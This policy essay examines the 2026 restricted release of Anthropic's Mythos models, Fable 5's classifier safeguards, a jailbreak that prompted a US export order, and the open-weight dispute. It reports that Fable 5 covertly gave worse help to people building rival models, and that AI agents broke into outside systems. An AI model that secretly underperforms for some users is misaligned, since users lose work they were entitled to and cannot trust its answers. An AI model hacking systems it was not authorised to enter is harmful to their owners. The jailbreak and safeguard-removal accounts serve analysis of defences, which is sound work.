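Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore right that patch lag leaves infrastructure exposed, and Toner's buffer doesn't solve that problem when it lasts only half a year. But their own plan would also have been difficult to carry out, because GLM-5.3 came from China and a longer delay would have needed Beijing's cooperation. They think China shares an interest in keeping weapons from terrorists, but the ban they propose on open weights concerns virology, so cyber capabilities would need a separate agreement. Even a successful agreement would have to last for years while the cost of training a similar model kept falling.

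If the buffer is short, defenders should probably assume that attackers will get into some of these systems and use the time to limit the damage. A water company can't replace its control software in six months, but it can disconnect some of it and train its staff to run the pumps by hand, which would save lives even if the flaw remained. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, the company should use less of the time for defence and more for remedy.

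The length of the buffer also depends on who might attack and how they get the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched within weeks of the Mythos announcement, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If the sceptics are right, paying customers had a similar model almost at once. OpenAI could still filter their requests and close their accounts, so the buffer was longer against attackers who needed an unrestricted model than against those who could disguise what they were doing.

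Governments could use the current buffer to prepare for the next one. Lawfare suggests that the Trump administration use the period after Mythos to hire technical staff, build resilience against new kinds of misuse, and set up a standard process for evaluating open models. These steps would have helped little by November 2026, but an agency with staff and tests already in place could start work as soon as a later buffer began.

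A six-month delay would help less against disease than against hacking. In that time, a government might be able to buy protective equipment and write rules for screening DNA orders, but developing new antiviral drugs and building factories to produce vaccines quickly would take years. A long delay is therefore worth much more here, and Hendrycks and colleagues' case for never releasing the weights of an expert-level virology model is stronger than their case on hacking. But the ban would still target a fixed level of capability, so it would get harder to enforce every year, and governments would need to have the vaccines and factories ready before it failed.

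## The restricted release of Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic chose to give defenders an adaptation buffer for hacking in 2026. On 7 April it announced that it would not sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised a public report within 90 days but did not set an end date. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview, but hoped to sell equally capable models once it could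 block their most dangerous uses.

Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The larger change was in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. In an experiment on the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

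The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, pointed out that a company also advertises its product when it calls it too dangerous to sell. He then checked one of Anthropic's claims, about a flaw in OpenBSD. He found the repair, dated 25 March, in the public history of OpenBSD's code, and the lines around it were about 27 years old. This confirms that the flaw was real, though another model might have found it too. Willison thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

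In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that open-weight models would catch up with the leading models at finding bugs in about six months. After that, he expected every ransomware gang to find and exploit flaws cheaply, without leaving traces for the police.

Stamos also described two possibilities. If Mythos was only a step beyond human ability, the number of flaws would be huge but finite, and defenders could fix them all. Alternatively, each new model might find kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined. A single delay is worth much more in the first case, because defenders only have to clear the backlog once. In the second, they would need another head start with every major release.

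### More than 10,000 flaws and 75 known patches

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, 45 days into the programme, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic reported that the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two worst grades. The internet company Cloudflare found 400 of these, along with 1,600 lesser bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

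Outsiders can't check most of the 10,000 flaws, because a public list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Anthropic did publish cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, which doesn't reveal the contents but lets people confirm later that the document hasn't changed. The hashes will eventually help outsiders check whether Anthropic was honest about those flaws, but they can't show how many of the others were serious.

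The figures for open-source software are more detailed. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and tracked what happened to the flaws at each stage.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, as of 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated this severe | 6,202 |
| Of those, flaws that outside firms or Anthropic had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that proved real | 1,587 |
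| Checked flaws that proved real and this severe | 1,094 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers, including some unchecked ones | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

The model's judgement was fairly good, since about 62% of the checked flaws deserved its severe rating. If the same proportion holds for the rest, the scan had found

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

severe flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 of them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a total of 1,596 reported findings and 97 confirmed patches, which is about 6%. That total appears to include the less severe flaws.

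Anthropic offered three explanations. Many reports were recent, and by convention maintainers have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder makes it public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Maintainers, often volunteers, were also already overloaded. Severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly.

Even if maintainers had fixed all 75 flaws in the roughly six weeks since the announcement, they would need more than six years to fix 3,870 at that rate. The real rate was likely to rise as the 90-day deadlines approached. But companies that owned their code were already much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. A lack of people to check and install fixes seems to have held back open-source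 projects more than a lack of AI.

If so, Anthropic may have spent its money on the wrong part of the problem. It offered 25 times as much in free use of the model as it gave in cash. The model can write patches as well as find bugs, so some of that free use probably sped up repairs. But a volunteer working through hundreds of reports in the evenings may need a salary more than a better tool for finding bugs.

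The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called Glasswing a fantastic PR move, complained that almost nothing had been patched, and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience is some evidence against that claim, although the comparison involves two versions of Firefox and perhaps two levels of effort. Anthropic's strongest evidence concerns exploits, which Schneier's complaint doesn't address.

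A five-month delay is long enough to fix a flaw if its report is handled quickly. If checking the flaw takes two weeks, patching it takes two more, and users get the customary 45 days or so to install the patch before anyone publishes the details, the whole process takes about ten weeks. If the report first spends three months in a queue, the process takes about 23 weeks and finishes after an attacker has a comparable model. In May, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed severe flaws.

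### Who had to wait

The first partners were mostly technology companies. On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had been poorly represented until then. The European Union's cybersecurity agency and NATO also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

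Power stations and hospitals are among the slowest places to install patches, so they had the most to gain from starting early, but they started late. There was a case for this order, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects every hospital that installs it, and Anthropic estimated that an attack on a typical new partner could affect over 100 million people. But hospitals also run specialised software that Microsoft doesn't maintain.

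Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. After the expansion, about 200 organisations had access to them, less than 0.2% of that number. Everyone else could use weaker models or wait for the partners' patches.

### Fable 5 and its safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of this class, to the public. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a new model only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. Anthropic added extra safeguards to Fable 5 and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards removed.

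The main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous subjects. When a classifier detects one, the Claude app passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's technical description of the two models, Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks and about as well as Mythos 5 on most other tasks.

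No classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so Anthropic set its classifier to block many requests that were probably harmless. Someone who tricks the classifier into allowing slightly more will then usually get through only with those harmless requests. The extra blocking inconveniences programmers who ask ordinary questions. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

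A week before this release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company changed its position. The safeguards must have been nearly finished on 2 June, because Anthropic says it and outside testers, including the American and British governments, spent thousands of hours attacking them before launch. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic did put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, which made the model more annoying to use but probably not more dangerous.

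The release shows that a developer can choose a different delay for each ability. The public got Mythos-class writing and programming after nine weeks but still had to wait for Mythos-class hacking. Anthropic also blocked frontier biology research in Fable 5 and planned access for vetted scientists, because it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help a well-resourced group develop weapons.

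These safeguards don't work if someone steals the weights. Anthropic thought a very capable state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological capabilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, but it didn't think any state was prioritizing such an attack.

### The hidden limits on building rival models

At launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately worse help to people building frontier language models, without disclosing this to them. After a backlash, Anthropic changed this on 11 June. Fable 5 now visibly switches these users to an Opus model, as it does for people who ask about hacking. The Stimson Center describes the hidden limit as one on distillation, but Anthropic's corrections to the system card describe a separate safeguard covering work such as building training systems and designing AI chips.

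Anthropic said it set the limit because Fable 5 might speed up other developers with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. The AI researcher Andrew Ng found the safety argument unconvincing. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Ng (2026) compares the limit to Microsoft forbidding people from using its tools to write competing software. He adds that Anthropic had benefited from open research, including the paper in which his former team at Google introduced the design behind today's language models.

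The safety argument has some substance, and Bostrom had made a similar one about careless rivals ten years earlier. But Anthropic would profit from the limit whether or not it made anyone safer, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive counted for more. The limit probably does little to slow OpenAI or Google, whose researchers have strong models of their own. It does more to hinder small developers, who most need someone else's model.

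Hiding the limit was much harder to justify. A researcher who unknowingly gets bad advice may abandon a good idea or blame the wrong part of an experiment. If the model openly refuses, the researcher can use a competitor's. The 2025 study of AI-enabled coups had warned that a shared model might secretly serve some users badly. A safety-minded company did a mild version of this for two days and described it in a public document, which a less scrupulous company might not do.

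### The June export order

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order, and calls the order unprecedented.

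The letter gave no details of the security concern, so the public account comes mostly from Anthropic, which had a stake in the dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner, got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

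If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear process set out in law.

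The order was also an odd response to a jailbreak, because if Fable 5 would help an attacker, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one. Meanwhile, the order cut off foreign companies that were using Mythos 5 to repair their software. The government might still have thought the order worthwhile if it mainly feared foreign spies, but it never made that case in public.

The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had trained another classifier, which stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming questions than before. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the remaining American and foreign partners. The order never covered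 Anthropic's other models, so partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview, and the damage to Glasswing was probably smaller than the headlines implied.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models, quick warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious jailbreaks are. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion.

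The government intervened with OpenAI as well as Anthropic, asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Who has access now

Anthropic widened access again over the summer. By 25 August defenders could use Mythos 5's cyber abilities through some security companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Anthropic had also set up a fund to help open-source developers fix flaws, which offered $35 million in Claude credits rather than cash.

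Since 6 October, people have applied through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three levels.

- Defense Access is for people who respond to attacks, study malicious software or confirm that a flaw is real. Companies and individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Up to 75 people in each organisation can use it.
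- Specialized Access is for tests of critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers. It allows up to 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move to this level.

All three levels include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, so an independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport can apply to use a newer model than the one Anthropic gave Apple in April. However, some safeguards remain at the lowest level. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

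### How long the head start lasted

The delay was different for every group, as the table shows.

| Who could use hacking ability close to that of Mythos Preview | When | Weeks after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 organisations | 7 April, and earlier for many of them | 0 |
| About 150 more, once they met security requirements | From 2 June | 8 |
| Users of some security companies' products | By 25 August | 20 |
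| Anyone able to run GLM-5.3 | About September | About 22 |
| Individual researchers whom Anthropic had verified | From 6 October | 26 |

Stamos's estimate of six months was quite accurate. The open-weight GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at building attacks after about five months. Stamos was talking about finding bugs, which is easier than exploiting them, so open-weight models may have caught up at that even sooner. But many partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, so their head start was close to six months.

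Other forecasts underestimated how fast these capabilities would spread. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class in six to twelve months, so December at the earliest. The Stimson Center cited the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months, which would put an open equivalent of Mythos between October and January. If the sceptics are right about GPT-5.5, paying customers waited only a few weeks for a comparable model.

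In a defender-first release, the last two rows of the table would be in the opposite order. An independent researcher who wanted to protect a small open-source project could download GLM-5.3 about a month before they could apply to Anthropic for Mythos. Before October, the researcher could apply only for looser safeguards on weaker Claude models. Checking identities takes time, and in April it would have been reckless to admit anyone with a passport and a plausible explanation. But once attackers can download a similar model, making verified defenders wait harms them and protects very little.

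### Whether the delay concentrated power

For a few months, Anthropic knew about more unrepaired software flaws than perhaps any other private company. On launch day, the journalist Kelsey Piper observed that the company now held powerful exploits for almost every software project people had heard of. Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, quoted her in Platformer and added that this centralised risk as well as power, because it gave thieves a much stronger reason to steal the model.

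Anthropic also had to decide whose infrastructure deserved early protection, and no law or agreed standard governed the choice. An American company will naturally think first of software that Americans use. The government of a small country might have given its own election system or hospitals priority over JPMorganChase, but it had no say in the decision. Anthropic seems to have recognized the problem, since it suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work.

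After the June order, Anthropic no longer made the decision alone. Ng sees both the limits on rival developers and the export order as displays of power, and considers the order the greater one. He expects other countries to invest heavily in alternatives that nobody else can cut off, as China did when the United States restricted its supply of computer chips. The Stimson Center thinks some countries may turn to Chinese AI. If they do, the order will have strengthened America's main competitor, though it was meant to keep American AI out of foreign hands.

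The Stimson Center also worries that governments can use safety measures to punish companies. The administration had already tried to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain because the company would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A judge blocked this while the case continued. This history makes the June order look suspicious, although Amazon's report was real and the government approached OpenAI too. When the government gives no reasons, the public can't tell whether it acted for safety or revenge, which is a good argument for the open legal process Anthropic asked for.

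The case for the original delay is still fairly strong. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April, it would have lacked the safeguards later built for Fable 5, and attackers would have had the model while Mozilla was still working through its 271 flaws. Willison and Stamos both thought some delay was necessary. The Stimson Center opposes restriction as a long-term policy but concedes that it may have been right for the first model of its kind.

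The delay also did little to increase Anthropic's lead, because keeping a model from the public for five months doesn't stop rivals from building their own or make it harder. OpenAI and Z.ai trained their own models and caught up roughly when outsiders had predicted. The limits on frontier AI development were an attempt to make it harder for rivals to build such models. They had less to do with protecting software than any other part of the episode, and Anthropic could have run all of Glasswing without them.

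The delay gave Anthropic, and then the US government, power over people who had come to rely on the model. A developer can cut off a hospital in the same way it cuts off a criminal, and in June the US government made Anthropic cut off everyone within hours. Davidson and colleagues' proposal to share dangerous abilities among several independent parties would not have prevented this, because all the parties were using one company's servers under one country's law. A foreign hospital would be better protected if it also had access to a model from a developer in another country, or a copy it could run itself. After September, both the hospital and anyone who wanted to attack it could download GLM-5.3, which neither Anthropic nor the US government can switch off.

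## The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

Two months before GLM-5.3 gave attackers a model close to Mythos Preview, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, led officials in Washington to consider keeping such models out of the United States. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it would be the largest open-weight model available, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. It also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, at a price 40% lower. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, had estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the frontier.

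K3 was much worse at hacking than at building websites. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The best models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 on none. In the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and it outperformed GLM-5.2 on both tests. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

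The administration nevertheless cited cybersecurity when it revived the idea of a ban, according to *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* in Tom's Hardware. Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a rule barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that Trump threatened to block access to Chinese models and that Beijing called such threats "technological bullying". Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that Beijing was itself considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

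### The July letter

On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restrictions. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft's August copy of the letter (2026) adds Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic never signed. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

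The letter argues for fast diffusion because open weights let a hospital or a start-up use advanced AI without training its own model, and because they create competition that spreads the gains from AI beyond a few companies. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They ask the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

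Many of the letter's signatories would profit from open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, and DoorDash, which uses several Chinese models, can avoid paying more for American ones. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, because the company had abandoned its early openness long before and mostly sells closed models. That same month, its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, wrote that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. But signing required little, since the letter doesn't commit any signatory to releasing a model.

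### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg went further on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks the way to make superintelligence safe is to give it to everybody, so that people and institutions with competing interests check one another. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with superintelligent hacking ability could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that ability, people would use it to repair the world's software.

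The analogy works best when both sides need the same thing. Two litigants with equally good lawyers are evenly matched, and a judge decides between them. But a hospital with a model as good as a ransomware gang's is still at a disadvantage if it takes a year to install a fix.

Zuckerberg opposes some measures that would slow the spread of AI and supports others. He says that innovations spread within months and that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable, so he opposes any rule that delays American releases by a month. He also opposes limits on foreign open models. But he supports the export controls that slow Chinese laboratories down, and he would give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could secure critical systems before the public release. This is a short defender-first release in which defenders get their head start while the model is still being trained.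 He wants power balanced between individuals and institutions, but he also wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

Meta had commercial reasons to like this philosophy. It makes its money from advertising, which the essay never mentions (PPC Land, *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*), and cheap AI hurts companies that sell models more than a company that sells ads. Earlier in the year, Meta had declined to publish the weights of its Muse Spark model, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. With the essay, it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model that runs on a single graphics card, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Meta's safety record was not reassuring either, since one of its models had hacked another company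 days before the essay appeared, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

### Amodei's three measures

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered his critics on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones are a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. Whether that government publishes any weights is irrelevant to this fear, because the most dangerous model might be one that only its army sees. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be misaligned.

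He proposes three measures.

1. Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
2. Deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.
3. Require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, while exempting weaker ones.

The first two measures lengthen the lag for rival states, and the third could lengthen it for the public. A mandatory test has little effect unless developers have to hold back models that fail it, so Amodei's policy could prohibit particular open models without prohibiting all of them. That seems reasonable for a model that can design a pandemic virus. People who say he opposes bans and people who say he wants to restrict open weights can both find support in his statement. He admits that the tests would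 have to be global, so China would have to agree to them.

His policy would suit Anthropic very well. The company sells only closed models, and the administration had accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A crackdown on distillation would directly protect Anthropic's product. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the company was also preparing to go public, at a valuation that might reach a trillion dollars. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center told DW that K3 owed a great deal of its success to Moonshot's talent, infrastructure and resources. If she is right, stopping distillation would slow Moonshot less than Anthropic's investors might hope.

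Zuckerberg and the letter stress the danger of an American company gaining too much power, which is neither of Amodei's two fears. This difference explains much of the disagreement, because people who mainly worry about Beijing want American laboratories to have a long lead, while people who mainly worry about those laboratories want a short one.

### The White House leaves open models out

Trump signed an order on 3 June requiring a framework for testing advanced models before release. On 4 August officials showed it to AI companies but didn't publish it, so the details come from unnamed people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. A developer can volunteer such a model for a 30-day review before release, during which the developer's own employees have limited access to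 it. The framework excludes open models and says nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

The government will spend a month examining a closed American model but won't examine an equally capable open-weight one, even though only the closed model can be withdrawn after release. This is backwards as a safety policy, but it makes more sense as a way to help smaller companies catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), says the administration seems more afraid of a closed oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

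Including open models would have done little about Kimi, because a Chinese company has no reason to seek Washington's goodwill, but it might have caught dangerous American releases. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that some companies that work with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit their models. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told the industry they were considering an extension to open models.

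### Weights that nobody can recall

Amodei and the letter's signatories agree that releasing weights is permanent. After the Kimi tests, AISI warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The permanence of an open release matters most when nobody knows how dangerous the model is. If a company learns weeks after launch that its closed model helps people make poisons, it can block those requests the same day. Zuckerberg proposes a similar approach to biological risks. He notes that attacks have been rare and says he would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. This is sensible for a closed model but doesn't work for an open one, because by the time the first example emerges, everyone who wants the weights has them. Developers of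 open models therefore have to rely almost entirely on tests done before release.

Attackers can also remove any safeguards an open model has. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, puts the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing. Often this isn't necessary. In a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the American models tested. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking, in which somebody else's text takes control of a user's AI agent, at least as well as every DeepSeek model. Resistance to hijacking protects honest users but does little to stop a criminal who holds the weights and can retrain them.

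The argument that released weights can't be recalled is strong, but it is weaker for hacking than for biology. A model that can exploit today's browsers will be less useful once developers have patched them, whereas a virus design stays dangerous until somebody makes and distributes a vaccine. Many users also want this permanence. When the June export order shut off Fable 5 for 19 days, its customers had to find a replacement, but nobody could have shut off a model running on their own servers.

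### Attackers and defenders with the same model

The best evidence for the letter's claim about defence comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. AI agents from OpenAI broke into its systems in July. When its staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Anthropic has since begun to verify defenders and aims to answer applications in two days, which is still slow for staff responding to a break-in.

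An attack in South Korea is evidence for the other side. Hackers breached several large banks and other financial institutions there in late September and early October. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the hackers used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

So open models have helped both attackers and defenders, and two cases can't settle which they help more. Amodei thinks no one should assume the answer. He expects biology to favour attackers, because a model might quickly show someone how to turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power, and that governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge. More computing power may help design a vaccine sooner, but it won't do much to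 speed up manufacturing the vaccine or giving it to billions of people. Zuckerberg's point about materials is better, though it fails if Amodei is right that the materials are easy to get.

### Dissidents

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues that open weights protect people against governments. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), he imagines an activist who has to plan a protest overnight. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy can steal them. She may not have a credit card that the company accepts. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, nobody else sees what she types, and nobody can cancel her account.

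This seems right, and no closed product gives her the same protection, since she would have to trust the company's promises. But she can't run Kimi K3. Even at half a byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of more than forty high-end gaming cards. Gladstein admits that the models that fit on a phone aren't powerful enough for the assistants that activists need. By Epoch AI's figures, a dissident with one consumer card may wait up to a year for frontier abilities, rather than the few months people usually quote, and Muse Glimmer may be more useful to her than K3.

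An activist also has to be careful about which model she downloads. The security firm CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned a subject such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even if it was irrelevant to the code. A Uyghur activist who used it to build a messaging app might get an app that the police could break into. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in any of these models, but an unintended flaw could also land the activist in prison. Gladstein's argument is strongest as a case for small, capable models from several countries.

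### What a ban could achieve

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. Amodei objects that banning American businesses from using these models wouldn't stop the people he worries about, such as terrorists and ransomware gangs, who generally operate outside legitimate business. They would download the same file from a server abroad. Law-abiding companies would lose a cheap product, and defenders like those at Hugging Face would lose a tool.

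This objection is decisive if the purpose is to prevent misuse, but weak if it is to prevent dependence on China, because the companies that might become dependent are the ones that would obey. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models with the telephone equipment that small American carriers bought from Huawei. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. New licences for some Chinese models already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If Beijing restricts access to the next generation, companies that built on the last one may be unable to upgrade.

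But the comparison leaves out how a ban would affect competition among American companies. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) warns that banning the best Chinese models could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. The government would be reducing Americans' dependence on Chinese companies by making them more dependent on these two.

### Open releases on a schedule

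The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls for American companies to supply an alternative to Chinese open-weight models. The leading laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let competitors cooperate against security threats such as distillation and theft without being liable for collusion. The paper proposes that any laboratory claiming the safe harbour must commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, and that each version must first pass an independent risk evaluation.

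The schedule is meant to help start-ups plan, because American open releases are one-off decisions and a start-up that builds on one can't count on a successor. Developers have increasingly turned to Chinese models, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. By April, models from Chinese laboratories received over 45% of the weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Regular American releases would let many hosting companies offer the same model and compete on price, as they already do with Chinese ones.

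The released models would have to be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the intellectual property of existing firms. The Manhattan Institute argues that such a zone exists, even if it is narrow. Some arithmetic suggests how narrow. Suppose a laboratory publishes weights *s* months after the model was at the frontier, and does this every *T* months. The lag of its newest open model grows from *s* to *s* + *T* and then drops back, so

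average lag = *s* + *T*/2

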